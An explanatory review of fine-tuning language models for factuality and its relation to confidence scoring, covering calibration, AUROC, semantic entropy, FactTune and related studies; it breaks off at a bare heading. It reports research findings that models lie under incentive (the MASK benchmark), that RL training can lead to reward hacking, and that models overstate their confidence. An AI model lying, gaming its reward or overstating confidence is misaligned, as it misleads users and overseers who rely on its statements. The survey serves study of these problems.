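# Fine-tuning language models for trustworthiness, and how it relates to confidence estimation

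## Correcting a model and checking its answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Both kinds sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Some researchers fine-tune the model to reduce wrong answers, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Others leave the model unchanged and score each answer afterward, hoping that wrong answers will get low scores so that someone can catch them.

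Fine-tuning might improve a model's answers but make them harder to check. The relationship between training and scoring therefore matters in practice to anyone who does both, though papers on scoring commonly treat training as a separate matter.

Researchers on both sides say they want trustworthiness, but the word covers at least two properties. Factuality is how well a model's statements agree with the evidence. Honesty is how well they agree with what the model represents internally, including the gaps in its knowledge. The difference mattered when the City of Amsterdam drew up criteria for choosing models. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in discussions of factuality, the city's advisers said they could accept a model that fails to answer as long as it is open about its limits. The researchers therefore scored honesty separately, and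 found across more than 30 models that high factuality did not imply high honesty.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, defined honesty differently. They first gave a model a prompt with an incentive to make a false statement about some fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a belief as accurate if it matched the truth, and a statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief. Over 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power spent on training (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Amsterdam's test is about admitting ignorance and this one is about contradicting a belief, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) covers both by defining honesty as self-knowledge plus self-expression. *The Singapore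 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

### The answer and the score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, have a compact notation for the scoring task. A model receives a question $q$ inside a prompt $p$ and returns an answer $a$. Self-detection then uses the model's own abilities, with no outside sources and no specially trained checker, to compute a score $c$ for that answer:

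$$a = LLM(p(q)), \qquad c = SD(LLM(\cdot),\, q,\, a)$$

A low confidence score $c$ marks an answer $a$ as probably wrong, so a user can discard it or look it up. Even an accurate score cannot correct the answer. Fine-tuning works on the left-hand equation by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the same question may produce a different $a$.

When $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant as the probability that the answer is correct, it is a confidence. Two properties make a confidence useful, and they come apart easily. One is calibration: of the answers that get 70%, 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_m$ in its bin:

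$$ECE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m\,\bigl|\,acc_m - conf_m\,\bigr|$$

The choice of bins is up to the researcher. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten intervals of equal width plus one for a confidence of exactly 1, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

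The other property is discrimination, which is whether correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

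Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 80 | 99% on every answer | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| C | 60 | 90% on correct answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.38 | 1.0 |

For model C, the 60 correct answers have a gap of 0.10 and the 40 wrong ones a gap of 0.80, which gives 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38, the worst calibration of the three. Yet a user who checks every answer below 85% will find all of model C's errors in 40 checks. With model A, 40 checks will find about 16 of the 40 errors, because the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With model B, they will find about 8 of 20. If nobody checks the answers, model B is the best choice. If someone can check and repair 40 answers, model C ends with no errors, while model B still has about 12.

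Model C's fault is also easier to fix. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods of post-hoc recalibration, including histogram binning, which groups answers by confidence and replaces the confidences in each group with the group's observed accuracy. For model C, this would raise 90% to 100% and lower 80% to 0% without changing any answers. This kind of remapping can't help model A, because model A gives every answer the same confidence.

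Some researchers report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), because it combines calibration with discrimination. A lower score is better. Model A gets 0.24, model B 0.196 and model C 0.262. Model B has the best score because of its accuracy, even though its confidence is of no use for finding errors. A single combined score can therefore hide poor discrimination.

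Real detectors can also rank answers better while being worse calibrated. Li and colleagues have a model write a justification for each candidate answer before it rates the one it gave. On GPT-3.5's answers to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this method had a higher AUROC than simple agreement among repeated answers (0.779 against 0.633), but also a higher ECE (0.157 against 0.047). In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that ranking and calibration "need not coincide". They scored true and false statements in eight languages. The probability of the whole sentence had a mean ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.57. Perplexity, which is based on the average probability per token, had a higher AUROC, 0.64, but an ECE of 0.48. Part of that error may come from rescaling, since perplexity is not a probability and the researchers had to convert it to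 the range from 0 to 1 before computing an ECE.

### Ways of scoring an answer

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) groups detection methods by the access to a model they require. Black-box methods need only the text the model returns, grey-box methods also need its output probabilities, and white-box methods read its internal states.

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question again. Self-consistency draws several more answers and sets $c$ to the share that match the original. Li and colleagues drew 30 from GPT-3.5, so 21 matches would give 0.7. SelfCheckGPT does something similar for longer answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes a version in which a language-inference model compares the answer with each sample, and the hallucination score is the share of samples that contradict the answer.

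Matching is awkward in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They draw ten answers, put two in the same cluster when each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the clusters:

$$SE = -\sum_{k} P(k)\log P(k)$$

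Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. It picks up arbitrary errors. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. It misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception from its training data. It also describes the question more than any one answer, so two rival answers to the same question share the same entropy, though at most one of them can be right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call the spread over all possible answers "uncertainty" and reserve "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct.

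A different approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Performance improved when the prompt also contained several other answers the model had produced. If a provider hides the probabilities, one can ask many times and count how often the model answers "True".

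One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026) sends the same model a second query asking for a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. A parser extracts the number from the reply, converts percentages and ten-point scores to that range, and records 0.5 if it finds no number. This method needs only one extra query and works on any model, but the stated confidence tends to be too high. Michael and colleagues collected stated confidence from 11 models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, they gave an average confidence of 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. On easy tests they were underconfident.

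Token probabilities give a confidence estimate without a second query. The common measure is the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in the answer, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log P(x_t)$, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the basic methods. But a token can be improbable either because the fact is doubtful or because there were several other ways to phrase it. In Li and colleagues' comparison, average token probability on GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.43 on commonsense questions and 0.32 on product reviews. Both are worse than guessing, which means that wrong answers had higher probabilities than right ones more often than not.

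Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Researchers train them on answers already marked right or wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell, in which such classifiers predicted whether statements were true more accurately than sequence probability did. Their weakness is that they need labelled examples similar to the questions they will later be used on. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier on the model's final hidden state performed worse when trained on one dataset and used on another.

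It is still unclear which family works best. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for their hidden-state classifier. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.595 for semantic entropy on a different benchmark, though that figure comes from the developers of a competing detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features. Yaldiz and colleagues ran many detectors on two models, and an excerpt from their AUROC results shows how much the detectors' ranking depends on the setting. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and GSM8K contains school-level maths problems.

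| Method | Needs | TriviaQA, LLaMA-3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, LLaMA-3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across rephrased questions | Text only | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.556 | 0.736 |
| Semantic entropy | Output probabilities | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | Output probabilities | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
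| Probe | Internal states, labelled examples | 0.850 | – | 0.815 | – |

Stated confidence is the best of these detectors on GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers but little better than chance on LLaMA's maths answers. A detector's AUROC therefore depends on the model as well as the detector, and switching models can change how the detectors rank. Fine-tuning also changes the model, though less drastically, so it could change the ranking too.

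### Ways of changing the answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gathered faulty solutions from several models, mostly to maths problems. They had GPT-4 locate, explain and correct the mistake in each, then trained other models on these corrections mixed with ordinary worked solutions. LLaMA-2-70B went from solving 81.4% of GSM8K problems to solving 83.5%.

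Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers, a reward function grades them, and the training shifts the model towards answers that earn more. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give the usual objective:

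$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ the model it started from. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes $\pi$ for drifting away from $\pi_{ref}$. Without this penalty, the model tends to exploit quirks of the reward function, so that it gets high rewards without doing what the designers wanted (reward hacking). The formula does not involve the confidence score $c$ unless $r$ is defined to include it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists two methods of this kind, RL from human feedback and DPO, among the techniques that reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

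### What "orthogonal" can mean

Li and colleagues call fine-tuning a model for better trustworthiness "orthogonal" to their own work, in one sentence that cites An and colleagues and Tian and colleagues but gives no reason. They also apply the label to methods that use token probabilities or fine-tune a model for calibration, because their own work is on black-box models. They apply it to separately trained evaluators and external tools as well, because those usually serve specific domains and their own method is general.

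The setting suggests reading "orthogonal" as a statement of scope. The experiments use GPT-3.5, GLM-4 and Gemini through the providers' text interfaces. Users of these interfaces don't have the weights and can fine-tune only where the provider sells that as a service, so a method meant for any black-box model cannot rely on fine-tuning. An and colleagues and Tian and colleagues trained Llama models, whose weights are open to anyone with the hardware. Limiting the scope this way is fair, but "orthogonal" suggests more than "outside our scope", and the stronger readings need separate treatment.

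Accuracy and the quality of confidence are different quantities, as models A, B and C show. Hu and colleagues make the related point that better alignment, meaning that a model's behaviour follows human goals more closely, does not necessarily bring better calibration, or the reverse. Still, different quantities can move together, as height and weight do.

Correcting a model and checking its answers mostly happen at different stages and need different access. Training comes before deployment and needs the weights, while the detectors that Yaldiz and colleagues catalogue score a response after it exists and do not interfere with its production. But the two kinds of work overlap. Probes, like training, need access to the model's internals. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses fine-tuning to support detection, as its title indicates. The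 paper by Tian and colleagues, one of the two that Li and colleagues cite, includes a variant that uses the model's own confidence as its training signal.

Fine-tuning a model for accuracy can also change how well a self-detector works, because $LLM$ appears in the equations for both the answer and the confidence score. After fine-tuning, the answer is $a' = LLM'(p(q))$ and the score is $c' = SD(LLM'(\cdot), q, a')$, so everything the self-detector reads, from repeated samples to activations, comes from the altered model. DPO, for example, raises and lowers the probabilities of particular answers, and several detectors use those probabilities. The notation therefore doesn't support treating the two kinds of work as fully independent. Using the old model to score the new model's answers would keep the detector fixed, but this would no longer be self-detection, and the old model may lack what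 the new one learned.

Fine-tuning could make an error detector more or less useful without changing the detector itself, because it changes which errors the model makes. For example, a model might give 40 wrong answers in 100, of which 20 vary from one sample to the next and 20 are misconceptions that it repeats every time. Removing either group would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%. If fine-tuning removed the unstable errors, semantic entropy would be useless for finding the misconceptions that remained. If it removed the misconceptions, semantic entropy could catch nearly all the remaining errors. An and colleagues measured only accuracy, which would be the same in both cases.

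## Training on preferences between more and less factual answers

In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune, a way to make a model's long answers more accurate without paying people to check them. It is one of the two works that Li and colleagues' "orthogonal" remark refers to. Tian and colleagues tested it on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, which are small and old by now, but later methods for long answers have kept much of its procedure.

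The labels are automated because human fact-checking is expensive. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. At that price, checking the 2,880 biographies in FactTune's training set would cost over $11,000.

### From sampled answers to a loss

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Tian and colleagues drew ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question.
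2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into atomic claims, which state one fact each.
3. Give each claim a truthfulness score between 0 and 1, and average the scores over the answer.
4. Compare every two answers to the same prompt and mark the one with the higher average as better.
5. Fine-tune the model on all the answers with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set give 12,960 pairs. The 900 medical training questions, with 15 pairs each, give 13,500. Ties drop out. DPO then minimizes this loss:

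$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. As before, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two logarithms into a probability that $y_w$ is the better answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the model is enough to lower the loss, so $\beta$ limits drift much as it does in the RL objective.

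At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{ref}$, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the better answer $e^5$ (about 148) times more likely and the worse one 148 times less likely. The difference is then $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$, $\sigma$ is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Over an answer of 150 tokens, a factor of 148 is an average change of only about 3% per token.

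The preference loss doesn't account for how far apart two truthfulness scores are. A pair scored 0.81 and 0.80 counts as much as a pair scored 0.90 and 0.40, even though a small scoring error could reverse the label on the closer pair. The loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's likelihood falls by a larger factor.

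### Two ways to score a claim

Only step 3 is specific to factuality, and Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of score for it. The reference-based kind uses FactScore, an existing fact-checking procedure in which a fine-tuned Llama model judges whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports the claim. A supported claim gets 1 and an unsupported one gets 0. This method needs a good reference text, which many subjects lack.

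The other kind of score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 rewrites the claim as a question, and Llama-1-7B answers that question 20 times. Software then groups matching answers and computes the share $p_k$ in each group. "Max confidence" is the largest share, and "expected confidence" is $\sum_k p_k^2$. If the model is well calibrated, an answer it gives with probability $p_k$ is right with probability $p_k$, so $\sum_k p_k^2$ is the chance that one answer drawn at random is right. Expected confidence is high where semantic entropy is low, and both use the same kind of repeated sampling.

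To see the difference between the two kinds, suppose one biography correctly says that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955, and another says 1953. Both claims become the question "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" If 14 of 20 new answers give 1955 and 6 give 1953, the expected confidence is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Tian and colleagues use this example.

| Claim in the biography | Wikipedia score | Max confidence | Expected confidence | Share of samples that agree with the claim |
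|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1955 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Born in 1953 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The last column shows ordinary self-consistency, which FactTune did not use. FactTune's two confidence scores depend only on the question, so each is the same for the right year and the wrong one. If a third biography mentions the cello instead of the birth year, and all 20 samples agree on the cello, that claim scores 1. Training on such scores can therefore teach a model which facts to mention, but it does not directly teach the model to change 1953 to 1955. Tian and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted answers that raise questions the model is likely to get right.

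Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, object that a score of this kind ignores the claim. A later comparison suggests that such a score is a weak detector. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, scored claims in biographies written by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Turning claims into questions and resampling the answers gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, while checking whether ten other whole biographies supported the claim gave 0.72 to 0.79.

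One cause is that the questions can be ambiguous. From the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model may write the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several correct answers because Ryan is also a comedian and writer. Disagreement among the sampled answers is then not evidence of error. A narrower question, such as whether Ryan was an actor, reveals the answer. Question resampling was also weaker for whole answers, which are what FactTune ranks, even though averaging over some 20 claims might cancel part of this noise. Its biography-level averages, using exact matching, correlated with accuracy at 0.29 to 0.57, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for support from other biographies.

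### What the training achieved

Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training set, and counted correct and incorrect claims with FactScore. Besides SFT alone, the baselines were Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, and two methods that leave the weights unchanged. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with true statements. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers when choosing each token. The results for Llama-2-7B, per answer, were:

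| Method | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.47 | 6.49 | 68.7% | 10.68 | 6.22 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.41 | 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 | 6.69 | 61.9% |
| ITI | 13.30 | 5.56 | 71.2% | 9.40 | 4.25 | 69.0% |
| DoLa | 13.25 | 6.50 | 68.4% | 9.87 | 6.06 | 62.7% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.32 | 2.76 | 88.0% | 13.29 | 2.97 | 80.9% |
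| FactTune, max confidence | 11.74 | 3.51 | 78.3% | 12.94 | 5.26 | 70.6% |
| FactTune, expected confidence | 12.68 | 3.69 | 79.7% | 12.80 | 5.19 | 71.0% |

According to the conference paper's abstract, the error rate was 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. The medical figure matches the table (38.1% to 19.1%), but the biography error rate there falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a 47% reduction. The first preprint by Tian and colleagues reported reductions of 58% and 40%, based on smaller test sets.

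Labels from Wikipedia worked better than labels from confidence. Compared with the SFT model that both versions started from, the Wikipedia version had a 62% lower error rate on biographies, and the max-confidence version had a 31% lower rate. The Wikipedia version also stated more correct facts than the SFT model, while the max-confidence version stated fewer. On Llama-1, the Wikipedia and max-confidence versions had nearly the same share of correct biography claims, at 81.2% and 81.9%, but the max-confidence version reached that share by making fewer claims, and its correct claims fell from 13.54 to 9.74 per biography. On medical questions, both versions made more correct claims than the SFT model.

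The gains were much smaller for a model already trained as an assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat, Wikipedia labels reduced the error rate from 22.6% to 17.9% on biographies and from 38.1% to 33.3% on medical questions. Max-confidence labels reduced the rates to 20.5% and 37.3%. These figures are probably more relevant, because almost everyone uses models that have already had assistant training.

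The researchers used FactScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so the Wikipedia version might have learned to score well on FactScore without becoming more accurate. To check this, they hired people to count errors in 25 answers per model. On Llama-1 biographies, the human-rated share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85%, close to the change in FactScore on the same task (67% to 92%). This is good evidence the improvement was real, though the sample was small and the raters used the same Wikipedia articles as FactScore. When GPT-4 compared the answers for fluency, it chose the Wikipedia version over the SFT model in only 33% of cases, but it chose the two confidence versions over the SFT model in 75% and 80%.

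The second method depends on GPT-3.5 as well as the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote the questions, and when the researchers replaced it with a simple tool that picks out names, the share of correct biography claims on Llama-1 fell from 82% to 74%. The samples came from Llama-1-7B even when the model being trained was Llama-2. The researchers did not measure calibration or AUROC after training, so their results do not show whether the same confidence scores could still find the remaining errors. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO can harm calibration.

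### Other confidence scores as labels

Several groups kept the pairs and the DPO loss but changed the score. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked the model whether each claim was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, as in the P(True) method. Unlike FactTune's score, this one depends on the claim. They argue that a model may "know" a fact but fail to "tell" it, and that it uses its knowledge better when judging an answer than when producing one.

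The model's judgments were overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it to judge answers, using about 82,000 prompts. Using the trained model's judgments gave higher factual precision on biographies than using FactTune's max confidence, and about 4 points higher than using the untrained model's judgments. But this training compared the model's sampled answers with known correct ones, so the method still relied on outside evidence, even though nobody checked the biographies.

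Chen and colleagues returned to scoring answers by how much they agree with each other. They sampled 30 answers per question, treated each sentence as a fact, and grouped similar sentences with a small language model. An answer gained one point for each sentence grouped with at least one other and lost one for each sentence left on its own. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair. This avoids most of the work in FactTune, which needs about 400 calls to GPT-3.5 and 4,000 sampled answers per person for ten biographies of 20 claims each. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 55.9% to 58.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 41.7% to 51.8% for the smaller Phi-3. Both results were better than those of FactAlign, which uses Wikipedia labels (57.1% and 47.1%). However, Phi-3 also made about a quarter fewer claims.

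Work on reasoning tasks also moved from detection to training. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer answers that many of its samples agree on. The paper calls ordinary self-consistency, which is applied when a model answers, an "orthogonal" approach, but it builds its training method from self-consistency, so "orthogonal" here cannot mean that the two methods are of no use to each other.

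Removing false claims usually shortens an answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that the better answer in a pair is often the shorter one, and that models trained with DPO pick up on this difference and write much shorter answers. Later methods try to account for useful detail as well as accuracy, though Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not fully reproduce any of the five methods they tested.

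Some of the newest work uses outside evidence to train a model's confidence. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks each step of a model's reasoning against web search results and labels it reliable or unreliable. It then trains the model to write these labels as it reasons and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. On biographies, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score, which combines accuracy with the number of correct claims, from 48.2 to 61.1, compared with 55.0 for RL with a search-based factuality reward. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) similarly uses search results to train a model's confidence in each claim. These methods correct the model's confidence first, whereas FactTune's second version used the model's existing confidence to improve answers.

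### Choosing training text by what the model believes

FactTune's results suggest that outside evidence makes better labels than a model's own judgment. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, in an experiment that separates the source of the training text from the method of filtering it.

The text was either Wikipedia or the model's own answers, ten per subject. The researchers split it into claims and filtered the claims in one of two ways. The external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter kept a claim if a probe on the model's hidden states predicted that it was true. Another model merged the remaining claims into a paragraph, or inserted a refusal if none remained, and the researchers trained on the result with plain SFT. They kept the same number of claims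 per subject in every condition because shorter answers tend to score better. As a further control, they kept claims at random.

This table gives the percentage of claims in the trained models' answers that Wikipedia supported:

| Training text | Biographies: Mistral | Gemma | Llama-2 | Medical: Mistral | Gemma | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
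| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 42.6 | – | 64.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Own answers, random filter | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

The missing figure is for Llama-2's probe, which rejected every Wikipedia claim. In both domains, the internal filter beat the external one by 4 to 8 points on the models' own answers. On a third task, plot summaries, the lead was 0.1 to 3.4 points. Yet the internally filtered text was less accurate. Wikipedia supported 79% to 86% of its biography claims and, by definition, 100% of those in the externally filtered text.

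The researchers attribute this result to familiarity. A true sentence about an obscure person may be unfamiliar to the model, and training on it may teach the model to make specific statements about people it has learned little about. The same could happen when one of the model's own answers is a lucky guess, because the external filter keeps true answers and training then rewards guessing. A probe that finds no sign of knowledge would remove such an answer. Consistent with this explanation, the internal filter's advantage was generally largest for rarer subjects, though not in the medical set. Short trivia questions gave more direct evidence that training on unfamiliar facts does harm. Training Mistral on correct answers lowered its accuracy from 68% to 44%, while training on its own filtered answers gave 71% to 73%, with no clear difference between the filters.

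Vagueness could also explain part of the gain. Where the filters disagreed, the internal one tended to keep shorter and less specific claims. For example, only the internal filter kept the claim that George Washington's mother remarried, and only the external filter kept the claim that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. Biographies with the same number of claims can therefore contain different amounts of information. Some of the trained Mistral's biographies were nearly empty, including one that contained only the statement that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work."

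All the trained models also said much less. Before training, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them supported. With the internal filter, it made about 10.5, roughly 8 of them supported, and it refused 29% of requests. The random filter, which does not assess truth, produced between a third and a half of the total improvement on biographies. A good part of the improvement therefore came from trading completeness for accuracy, but the other two filters did better than the random one, so the choice of claims matters too.

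The internal filter also depends on Wikipedia, because the researchers trained each probe on claims about separate subjects (250 people, for biographies) that MiniCheck had already labelled. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with FactTune. FactTune used untrained resampling to produce one confidence score per question, whereas the probe scored each claim and had learned from outside labels which internal patterns go with truth. The two studies also differ in training method, so they don't show how much each factor contributes. They do suggest that a modest amount of outside evidence may be more useful for training a probe to read a model's internal patterns than for checking every training example.

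### Errors the model holds confidently

A model's own judgment can help with errors that it makes only some of the time. If it gives the right year in 14 of 20 samples, it has some knowledge of the answer, and training can favour the majority answer or steer the model away from the topic. But suppose all 20 samples wrongly say that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1953. Max confidence and expected confidence are both 1, so the false claim scores higher than a true claim on which the samples were split, and FactTune would prefer an answer that contains it. Scoring whole answers by their agreement has the same problem. The justification for expected confidence fails here because it assumes good calibration, and a perfectly calibrated model would never give the same wrong answer in every sample.

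Such errors are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's main answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

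They then tested detectors on four models, measuring each kind of error separately. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. On the self-consistent errors, P(True) had 0.53 to 0.75, and probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had 0.75 to 0.86. The hidden states therefore carry some evidence against a wrong answer that the model always gives, and a probe-based filter could remove some claims that pass a resampling check, though it would still miss many. A filter can only remove a false claim or replace it with a refusal, because the model's own answers don't contain the correct fact.

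A second model can supply some of the missing evidence. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on another model's hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors in every model tested. This evidence could in principle be used to label training pairs, but Tan and colleagues used it only for detection.

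Training a model on its own confidence therefore mainly affects errors that vary between samples. It may also reinforce errors that the model repeats consistently, which would make resampling less effective at catching errors afterwards. Neither Tian and colleagues nor *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* separated the remaining errors into these two kinds, so the size of this effect in their models is unknown.

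## Five factuality training methods tested again in 2026

Tian and colleagues tested FactTune themselves, and the evidence for most later methods also comes from their designers. These results are hard to compare because each group chose its own model, training data, questions and metric. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five of these methods. They rebuilt each method as closely as they could, applied all five to the same model, and ran the same tests on every version. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and none made the shared model substantially more factual.

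### Counting supported claims

Four of the five methods use counts of supported claims in training, and the study also uses such counts to test long answers. As in FactTune, a program splits an answer into claims and checks each one. If $S$ of the $T$ claims have support, the usual measures are precision, recall and their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

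Precision alone favours an answer that makes one safe claim. True recall would require a list of everything worth saying, which nobody has, so $R_K$ assumes that a complete answer contains $K$ supported claims. If $K$ is 20, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 25 has precision 0.40, recall 0.50 and F1 0.44.

FactScore, the factuality metric that Tian and colleagues used, suits only biographies. SAFE covers other subjects and includes a step that discards irrelevant claims. VeriScore's designers objected that this step also discarded many verifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, checks them against web search results, and gives credit for supported claims whether or not they are relevant.

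### The five methods

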